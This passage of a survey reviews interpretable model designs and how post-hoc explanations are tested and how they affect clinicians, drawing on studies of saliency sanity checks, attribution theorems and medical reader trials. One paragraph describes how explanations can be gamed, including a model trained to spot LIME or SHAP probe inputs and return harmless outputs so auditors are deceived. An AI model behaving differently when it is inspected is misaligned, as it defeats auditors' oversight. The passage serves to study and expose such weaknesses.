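| Concept bottleneck | Knee arthritis, typical error | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Concept bottleneck | Bird species, images misclassified | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtoPNet on VGG-19 | Cropped birds, images correct | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | Cropped birds, images correct | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Neural additive model | Deaths in intensive care, AUC (1 is perfect) | 0.830 | 0.832 |
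| Neural additive model | Californian house prices, typical error | 0.562 | 0.492 |

The additive model's error on house prices is 14% higher than the unrestricted network's, which is too large a gap to ignore. The bottleneck's advantage on knees is also less impressive than it looks, because only the bottleneck had concept labels. When Koh and colleagues trained an unrestricted network to predict the same labels as an extra task, its error on knees was 0.425, almost equal to the bottleneck's, and its error on birds was 16.2%, clearly lower than the bottleneck's. Readable models are often accurate enough, but a hospital has to test this for each task, as Rudin's weaker rule would require.

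Rudin accepts that readable models take more expert time but argues that using a flawed model is worse. For concept bottlenecks, experts spend much of that time labelling. A bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the knee X-rays matched an ordinary network trained on all of them, but each X-ray needed eleven labels instead of one, so the bottleneck still needed almost three times as many labels in total. That trade-off makes sense if patients are hard to recruit and a radiologist is already looking at each image, but not if images are plentiful and radiologists are busy.

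The argument is weakest for images, sound and text, because their individual raw inputs mean nothing on their own. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) replies to Rudin that models of such data may still need post-hoc explanations, as do existing systems that nobody can rebuild. It also cites a study of two public policy areas, which found that readable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes. Rudin's answer for images is ProtoPNet, but a similarity score that people can't verify by eye is far less transparent than a list of three rules.

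Readable designs can also limit discovery. Rudin argues that a transparent model might find the same hidden patterns as a black box, and the shape of a curve in an additive model can indeed surprise a doctor. But a strict concept bottleneck can't help a biologist find a new concept.

### Concept bottlenecks built with language models

Language models can now supply concept labels, which makes bottlenecks cheaper to build and extends them to text. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to score how well each adjective on a list describes a message, then uses the scores to recognise hate speech and replies that counter it. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a caption of the image, and a text classifier chooses the class from that caption alone. For the classes with the most errors, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy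 by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. However, the researchers took that concept from the correct class, so the test shows that the classifier responds to its caption but doesn't show that a user who doesn't know the answer could correct the classifier's mistakes.

Cheaper labels don't prevent leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict "male". The paper measures leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least related to the answer. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts does better, those predictions contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

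*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests this by scrambling the concept scores. If a model depends on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should then fall to chance (10% for ten classes). A popular "label-free" bottleneck, which takes its scores from a network that matches images with text, leaked strongly. The study's model, which represents how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

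The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens with them. They placed a concept layer just before the model's output, so the score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions. Some contributions come from named concepts, and the rest come from a residual part that represents whatever those concepts don't cover. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

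Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison can't show how much the concept layer lowers performance, because the models differ in other ways. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and found that it lowered performance slightly. This gap did not grow as they increased the computing power a thousandfold. The share of the prediction that passed through concepts instead of the residual rose with scale.

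The exact sum covers only the last step, though, and an ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is. A chemist could see that the concept "toxicity" raised the score of a word, but would need attributions, probes or sparse autoencoders to find out what in the text or the network had activated it.

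## Testing whether an explanation is true of the network

A chemist who uses an attribution to find out what activated a concept needs some reason to trust the attribution. Researchers have no correct explanation to compare it with, so they work out what should happen if it is faithful and check whether it does. For example, a heatmap should change if they erase what the network has learned.

### Scrambling the weights

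In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its heatmap looks like the trained network's, the heatmap can't be showing what the trained network learned.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector produced similar outlines without a network or training data. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible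 in its map, although the signs of the attributions soon bore no relation to the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can't have learned any real connection between images and labels, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence. If a heatmap for CT scans stayed the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, a radiologist could learn nothing from it about how scans relate to disease.

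The table lists these results beside more recent ones. The 2026 column draws on the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and on experiments in three 2026 papers. *Playing the Network Backward* covers two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compares networks of different sizes, and *qZACH-ViT* presents a transformer for medical images.

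| Method | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Passes | Passes; among the most sensitive on convolutional networks |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Passes in part; sensitive on convolutional networks, almost unchanged on vision transformers |
| Guided backpropagation | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outlines remain | Changes more than other methods on the medical transformer |
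| LRP | Not tested | Passes in the survey; one version keeps much of its structure in experiments |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | Not tested | Maps keep the outlines of the image |

The verdict can depend on the similarity measure. The medical transformer's own heatmaps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means that the values are proportional, which suggests a clear failure. But the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, which suggests the opposite. Smooth maps easily produce this contradiction. For instance, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though they rank the three patches in opposite orders. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also argued that the choice of tasks may have confounded some of the 2018 results.

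Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method for debugging, but a pass is only weak evidence that the method's explanations are faithful to the network, because a heatmap that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also pass.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels matter. It removes parts of the image in order of importance, according to the heatmap, and records the score after each step. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.9. An empty image would score 0.1, a hazy patch adds 0.5, the outline of the heart adds 0.2 and a rib adds 0.1. Two heatmaps rank these parts differently:

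| Order of deletion | Start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haze, heart, rib | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rib, heart, haze | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The first heatmap is better because the score falls faster, which gives a lower average. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, which measures much the same thing. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the most important parts first, so a higher average is better. On this test, the first heatmap would average 0.6 and the second 0.4.

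Deleted pixels have to be replaced with something, and an X-ray with a black rectangle over one lung is unlike anything the network saw in training. As with the grey square in occlusion, the network may react to the rectangle itself. If the rectangle lowers the score by 0.3 wherever it is placed, deleting a rib that contributes only 0.1 lowers the score by 0.4. A heatmap that highlights the rib would then do well on the test, even though the network barely uses the rib.

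Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. They repeated the deletion test with different fillings for the deleted pixels, such as zeros, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the filling.

They proved that this happens even with a linear model. Suppose two inputs have weights of 2 and 1 and values of 1 and 3. Setting each to zero in turn lowers the score by 2 and 3 respectively, so the second input matters more, and this test favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score twice as much for the first input, which favours plain gradients. A researcher who wants a particular method to win can therefore choose replacement values that favour it.

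Insertion rankings were more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. The test therefore mostly rewards methods that quickly make a strange image look normal. No filling that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic. They generate a filling for each network that leaves its last internal layer inactive. This improves the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image realistic, but does not eliminate it.

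### Removal with retraining

Picard and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues' argument that a score may fall because the input is strange, not because information was lost. To separate the two causes, researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new network on the damaged images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with black rectangles, low accuracy probably means that the deleted pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks.

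Retraining means that the test examines a different network from the one being explained. Suppose haze appears in both lungs and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful heatmap highlights the left lung, but when that region is deleted, the new network learns to use the right lung and is just as accurate, so the heatmap looks worthless. Retraining therefore suits a biologist who wants to know where the information is better than an engineer who wants to know what a particular network does. It is also slow, since comparing five methods at five levels of deletion takes 25 training runs.

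### Networks with a planted rule

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by planting a rule in the data, such as "any message containing this word is urgent", and checking whether an explanation reveals it. They first have to confirm that the network learned the rule, because it may get the right answers another way.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants six kinds of rule in six text models and keeps only the cases where the model follows the rule. Some methods did worst when any one of several trigger words was enough to set off the rule. Removing one word at a time found the triggers with a precision of 0.64 to 0.66, so about a third of its top-ranked words were wrong. LIME's precision fell to 0.49 when there were many triggers, while Kernel SHAP and a related method stayed between 0.97 and 0.99.

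As with occlusion, removing one word at a time gives no credit to words that can substitute for each other. If a message contains both "fire" and "flood" and either would make it urgent, both words get 0 credit. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because whichever word is added first raises the urgency score from 0 to 1. The comparison of transformer methods by You and colleagues, described earlier, used the effect of removing single tokens as one of its measures. A method that correctly credits two interchangeable words would score worse on that measure.

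A planted rule has a known answer because it is simple, so success on trigger words is limited evidence that a method will work on tumours or molecules. For a network trained on real data, researchers can instead test explanations by changing the network's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) strengthened or weakened each of 116 features from a sparse autoencoder and compared the effect with the feature's SHAP score. For a linear classifier, the correlation was 0.26 for the size of the effect and −0.05 for its direction. Integrated gradients did no better, while the weights of a simple probe predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41. This experiment therefore gives no support for reading a positive SHAP score as "this feature raised the output".

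### When methods disagree

In the earlier flu example, three methods gave three different explanations of the same four scores. Explanations of real networks can differ too. For one retinal scan in *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion methods highlighted a narrow region near the bottom, while Grad-CAM and the model's own heatmap highlighted a wider area. These maps don't necessarily contradict each other, because each method measures something different. But a doctor who sees only one map wouldn't know that other methods highlight different areas.

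Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about this, showing them real cases from a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each case included the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the other method's factors did. For another patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

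The conflict did not worry the clinicians much if the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One doctor preferred one of the methods because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility.

This attitude makes sense for an alert that only prompts a visit to the bedside. However, every alert in the study was correct, and clinicians on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is correct. We can't tell from the interviews whether conflicting explanations would help them notice a false alarm or just confuse them. Disagreement is also a bigger problem when someone acts on the explanation itself, as when a chemist uses it to choose which part of a molecule to change.

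Even a single method can rank features differently after a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank correlated features both faithfully and consistently when equally good models can rely on different ones. Suppose one model predicts kidney disease mainly from one blood marker, and a second, equally accurate model uses another marker that rises and falls with the first. A method must either change its ranking between the models, be wrong about at least one of them, or decline to rank the two markers. The core argument takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

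### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved the limit on complete and linear methods mentioned earlier. The limit applies even to a single, fixed model and concerns questions about what the model would do if an input changed, such as whether higher blood pressure would raise a patient's risk score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the score at all.

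Two models with a single input can both give a score of 0.2 at the baseline and 0.5 for the patient. Near the patient's value, one model's score may rise as the input increases while the other's falls. A complete method must give the input an attribution of 0.3 in both models, so the attribution doesn't show which way the score would move if the input increased slightly. If the method is also linear, the argument extends to models that add up a separate function of each input, because each input must get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

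The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image or a whole training set. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in any given way near the patient and differently further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. SHAP and integrated gradients give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it.

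Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If a rule always has at least an 80% chance of recognising a rising score, it also reports a rise at least 80% of the time for some models whose score is falling. The user could do as well by ignoring the attributions and randomly answering "rising" 80% of the time.

A theorem about all possible models may not reflect how attribution methods perform on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which depend on the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some tabular datasets.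 On images, no method did much better than guessing.

The attributions still divide up the difference between the prediction and the baseline, as their definition requires, so they are not false. But "blood pressure contributed +0.3" does not imply that a lower blood pressure would lower the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly, by changing the input and running the model again. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5% can move the score by more than 1%. If the score can't change faster than the pixel does, then according to their formula, five predictions at random pixel values would detect such a change 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For a watermark that covers ten pixels, the test takes about 20,000 predictions, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct tests therefore work best for narrow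 questions. For example, a radiologist who suspects that the model relies on the hospital's label in the corner of the image can have someone erase the label and see whether the prediction changes.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that post-hoc explanations of complex networks are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and that experts should instead check a model's outputs against real outcomes. Hospitals need such checks in any case, but a model that relies on a shortcut will pass them if the shortcut also works in the test data.

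### Same predictions, different explanations

Some changes to a model alter its explanations without affecting any prediction. Suppose the score is 2x, and a programmer adds 10 to every input and makes the model subtract 20 from the result. The gradient is still 2, but for an original value of 1, gradient × input goes from 2 to 22. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero changes by the same amount, unless the user moves the baseline too. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, includes this as a test because any change in the explanation must be unwanted.

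Changes inside the network can have similar effects. Jain and Wallace constructed very different attention weights that left a model's predictions almost the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) examines gradients with respect to a network's weights, which engineers use to decide which weights to remove. In the small example network, the earlier change doubled unit A's incoming weights and halved its outgoing weight. That change also halves the gradients for the incoming weights and doubles the gradient for the outgoing one. An engineer might therefore remove different weights from two networks that compute the same function.

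People can also manipulate explanations on purpose. Gradients may differ sharply between nearly identical images, so an attacker can look for a tiny change to an image that changes the heatmap but not the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues mentioned two studies of such manipulation in 2018. *Playing the Network Backward* discusses one defence, which is to replace the network's on-off units with smooth ones. This limits how much a small change to the image can alter the gradient, but developers have to train the network that way from the start. LIME and SHAP can also be fooled, because they query the model with unrealistic inputs. A dishonest developer could train the model to recognise those inputs and return harmless predictions for them. An auditor who receives only the explanations and can't run the model has no good protection against this.

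### Clinicians and models as judges

Tests on the network can't show whether an explanation is useful to an expert. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) gives developers and reviewers of medical AI 14 items for evaluating explanations. Clinicians rate each explanation on four-point scales for its relevance, its coherence with medical knowledge, and whether they can act on it. These ratings can differ. For example, a long hospital stay is relevant to a patient's risk, but a doctor can't act on it, so Brankovic and colleagues advise against showing it on the main display.

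Under the more technical items, developers should report how much the explanations vary when they resample the data or retrain the model, and how often different methods agree on the important features and the direction of their effects. They should also compare the main factors behind correct and incorrect predictions. These requirements are sensible, and developers of most published medical models could meet them with modest effort.

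The checklist's "correctness" item compares explanations with a medical ground truth, such as the region of a scan that contains the disease. If a network relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation will highlight the shortcut and score worse than an unfaithful one that highlights the tumour. A low score therefore shows a problem with either the model or the explanation, and only tests on the network can show which. The checklist is provisional, and its developers want a wider panel of experts to revise it.

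Studies with people are slow and expensive, so in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried to replace the participants with AI. They gave adapted versions of five earlier user studies to 14 models that can read text and images, then checked whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

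These figures are less impressive than they look. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all possible orderings of three things have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the right one. The models' rankings are also less reliable where people's results were close together. Kenny and colleagues left a second, text-based reliance task out of their main results because the models were already so accurate without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers.

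Only one of the studies had involved experts, 70 healthcare professionals who used explanations to improve a model's training data. Agreement in that study averaged 0.57, with wide margins of error, and two of the three Claude models came closer to reversing the professionals' ranking than to matching it. Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI participants to choose which explanations to test on people, but not to replace those tests.

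## Effects on clinicians' trust, reliance and accuracy

Clinicians always see an explanation together with a prediction, so experiments have to separate the effects of the two. Suppose radiologists start using an AI that displays a diagnosis and a heatmap, and their accuracy rises from 75% to 83%. They might have improved just as much with the diagnosis alone. Researchers therefore compare three conditions: no AI, the prediction alone, and the prediction with its explanation. The difference between the first two is the effect of the prediction, and the difference between the last two is the added effect of the explanation.

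Often the same clinicians go through all three conditions in that order. This design needs few participants, because researchers can compare each clinician's results with their own earlier ones. But the explanation always comes last, when the clinicians have had the most practice and may remember some of the images. Assigning clinicians to separate groups at random avoids this problem but needs many more participants.

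### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by how far a clinician moves towards the model's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a clinician moves from a first estimate toward the model's. If a sonographer estimates that a fetus is 200 days old, sees that the model estimates 220 days, and settles on 213, the weight is (200 − 213)/(200 − 220) = 0.65, so the sonographer moved 65% of the way to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means that the clinician adopted its estimate. Negative values mean that the clinician moved away from the model's estimate, and values above 1 mean that the clinician overshot it. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the model's. For example, moving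 from 219 days to 217 when the model estimates 220 gives a weight of −2. Nicolson and colleagues used this measure in their Oxford study of fetal age, and therefore left out cases where the first estimate was less than a week from the model's.

A high weight of advice can reduce or increase a clinician's error. A sonographer who first estimates a fetus's age at 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and revises to 213 has a weight of advice of 0.65. If the fetus is really 215 days old, the revision reduces the error from 15 days to 2. If it is 195 days old, the error rises from 5 days to 18. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also checked whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one. Moving towards the model is appropriate reliance if its estimate was closer and over-reliance if it was further away. Their definition counts any movement, so a one-day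 change is as much reliance as fully adopting the model's estimate.

### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar took part in the Oxford study. In each of three stages, held at least 24 hours apart, they looked at 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads, from 13 to 42 weeks, and estimated the gestational age in each. In the second stage they also saw the model's estimate, a range about two weeks wide. In the third they saw heatmaps and the parts of training images that the prototype network had matched to the new image. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, so nobody in the study had training in judging age by eye.

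The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the predictions, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The researchers' test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. A paired analysis of each clinician's published change in error gives an average improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. This is not significant either, but a study of ten people can't rule out a useful benefit. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it every time.

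Explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model. Their average weight of advice went from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%. Confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly at both steps, from 3.18 to 3.33 and then to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Trust did not change significantly after the explanations, although agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1.

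The effect varied widely between clinicians. With the explanations, six clinicians made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of the images to 98%. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error grew by 4.4 days. This clinician reported that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians, anything that discouraged them from following it was likely to make them less accurate, whether or not their objections to the explanations were reasonable. A third clinician wrote that evidence of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

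Clinicians who found the explanations helpful were more likely to improve (a correlation of 0.74). In earlier studies, by contrast, doctors' opinions of an explanation did not predict its influence on them. But the researchers only asked clinicians how helpful the explanations were after the last stage, and nothing they knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore couldn't use these results to decide which staff should see explanations.

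### Brain tumours and melanoma

Larger studies have found a similar average effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which people judged or used explanations of medical images. In one of the better-designed studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant and amounts to one more correct scan for every five neurosurgeons. Explanations led neurosurgeons to change some of their decisions, and 31% of those changes were for the worse.

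Heatmaps show where in an image a network's evidence lies, but not what that evidence is. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to show both. Their network detects characteristics that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if at least two are present. The display names each characteristic and outlines its location. Dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected the usual rainbow-coloured heatmaps because they obscured the lesion.

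In one experiment, 116 clinicians had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's predictions and 73.2% when explanations were added. The difference between the last two was not significant (p = 0.34). Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was about 12% higher with explanations than with predictions alone, and their trust in the AI's diagnoses was about 18% higher. But clinicians who saw explanations were also shown how certain the network was, which may account for part of these increases.

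The clinicians became noticeably more confident without becoming clearly more accurate. Their agreement with the AI also rose slightly but significantly, from 77.1% to 79.5% of images. When the AI was wrong, their agreement with it rose from 63% to 67.9%. That increase could be due to chance, but hospitals should worry about clinicians agreeing more often with wrong diagnoses, and the study gives no sign that better-worded explanations helped clinicians catch errors. When a clinician and the AI both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if they had given similar reasons, but the correlation was only 0.23. For moles, it was slightly negative.

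Explanations helped more in a later study by the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each and scored 79.9% with predictions and 82.7% with explanations. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The researchers suggest that explanations may have helped more this time because the network was more accurate, the display included only the explanation the network was most confident about, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence for every image.

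A simpler possibility is that the effect came from practice. Every dermatologist saw the explanations in the second round, at least two weeks after the first, with the same images in the same order. The researchers cite evidence that doctors rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, but that evidence comes from radiology, and practice could help even someone who remembers no particular image. A group that saw only the predictions in both rounds would have shown whether practice was responsible.

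### Accurate explanations of a biased model

Explanations that mainly help clinicians use a good model are convenient, but regulators hope they will also help clinicians check the model. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. This review helps safety only if clinicians can tell when the logic is wrong.

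Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how AI predictions and heatmaps affect clinicians' diagnoses in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions, and a random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

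The bias was strong enough that one model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age from the X-ray and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs, so clinicians who saw them had good reason to ignore the model.

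Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. Heatmaps therefore offset an estimated one-fifth of this loss, but the confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have had no effect. Even a gain of 7.2 points, which is more than half the loss, would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

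Because the trial compared separate groups, practice can't explain its results. It is the best evidence so far that doctors do not reliably use heatmaps to detect a faulty model, even when the heatmaps are accurate and the fault is large. But the trial tested only one kind of explanation, and doctors who see a heatmap over the ribs must still guess that the model has learned to recognise old age. Telling them this in a written sentence might have worked better.

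Other experiments with wrong advice had similar results. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of mammograms in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions, even though people had drawn these explanations by hand for the experiment. Nicolson and colleagues mention research on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

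*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* examined whether doctors look more closely at an AI's explanations when its advice is unsafe. Doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, patient data and an experimenter playing the nurse. They then prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were safe and some were not. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

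### Faulty explanations of insulin doses

The JAMA trial paired a bad model with accurate explanations. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, also tried the reverse. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The explanation lists the ten most important factors, including pairs that matter in combination, each scored with an extension of Shapley values.

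Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, and the researchers measured how far these were from the doses that three specialists had agreed on. The average difference was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommended dose, and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The total improvement was significant, but neither step was significant by itself. If the researchers had not tested the recommendation alone, they could have reported a clear benefit of "explainable AI" without any evidence that the explanations mattered. Clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 out of ten without AI to 7.79 with the recommendation and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

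For ten patients, the researchers then kept the model's dose but shuffled the factors and scores to make a false explanation. Specialists checked that these explanations made no medical sense. The clinicians, who did not know about the change, benefited less from the AI than with proper explanations, and in some cases did worse than without it. Junior clinicians were affected most. The researchers used a score that combines accuracy with confidence, so part of the effect may be that the false explanations made clinicians unsure of a good dose. Either way, a poor explanation can make good advice less useful, and a hospital avoids that risk if it shows only the dose.

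What counts as a proper explanation here is debatable. He et al. had specialists review the explanations and added rules to make them fit medical knowledge, which raised the share of fully correct items from 52.5% to 74.3%. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had been halved and their blood sugar after lunch had risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose, which makes no sense. In the revised explanation, it raised the dose. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the dosing model, so if the model really had responded in the wrong direction, the revision would have hidden the fault behind a more plausible explanation.

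### Who benefits, and from which explanations

The junior clinicians in the insulin study improved significantly with AI and explanations, while the senior ones hardly changed. Nicolson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, where explanations could help clinicians who were not experts in reading X-rays but did not significantly improve the experts' performance. One likely reason is that experts make fewer errors to begin with.

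The first melanoma study found the opposite. Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from the explanations, and those who rarely practised it did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. Chanda and colleagues point out that their explanations use a technical vocabulary that benefits people who already know it. Their second study measured experience in years instead of familiarity with dermoscopy, and found no relationship between experience and benefit. Seniority is therefore a poor guide to who will benefit. Whether a clinician understands the explanation's terms and still has something to learn from it seems to matter more.

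Comparisons between types of explanation are harder to interpret, because few measure accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues give most weight to an experiment with 118 people, each of whom saw one of three explanations: counterfactual images, LIME, or relevance maps from LRP. Counterfactuals scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts and no group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals improve doctors' diagnoses.

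Three studies of prostate scans involved radiologists. In two, with ten radiologists each, attribution methods either did not help radiologists find lesions or were rated poorly, mainly because they highlighted the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive system that explained its findings through clinical concepts, with positive results for their understanding, trust and scoring accuracy. This fits the idea that a named finding is more useful to doctors than a coloured area, but the systems differed in many other ways, and seven radiologists are too few to confirm it.

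More detailed explanations do not always help clinicians. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the researchers added maps of the tumour's location and further information to the AI's output, and the clinicians found the fuller displays harder to understand. Radiologists who used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread described a similar trade-off in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*. They most trusted the explanation that best matched their own reasoning, but it took more mental effort. A simpler one let them check individual lesions and notice some local errors, but did not show how the AI had reached its overall classification. A more abstract one often reduced their trust.

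### What the positive results compare

The review by Ud Din and colleagues doesn't show how often explanations themselves helped, so its mostly positive results need not contradict the evidence above. Of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect, 6 a mixed one, 4 none and 1 a negative one. But the 23 include both comparisons with AI without explanations and comparisons with no AI at all. When the comparison is with no AI, the predictions alone may account for the whole improvement. The review lists the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive examples, although 5.2 of those 6 points came from the predictions.

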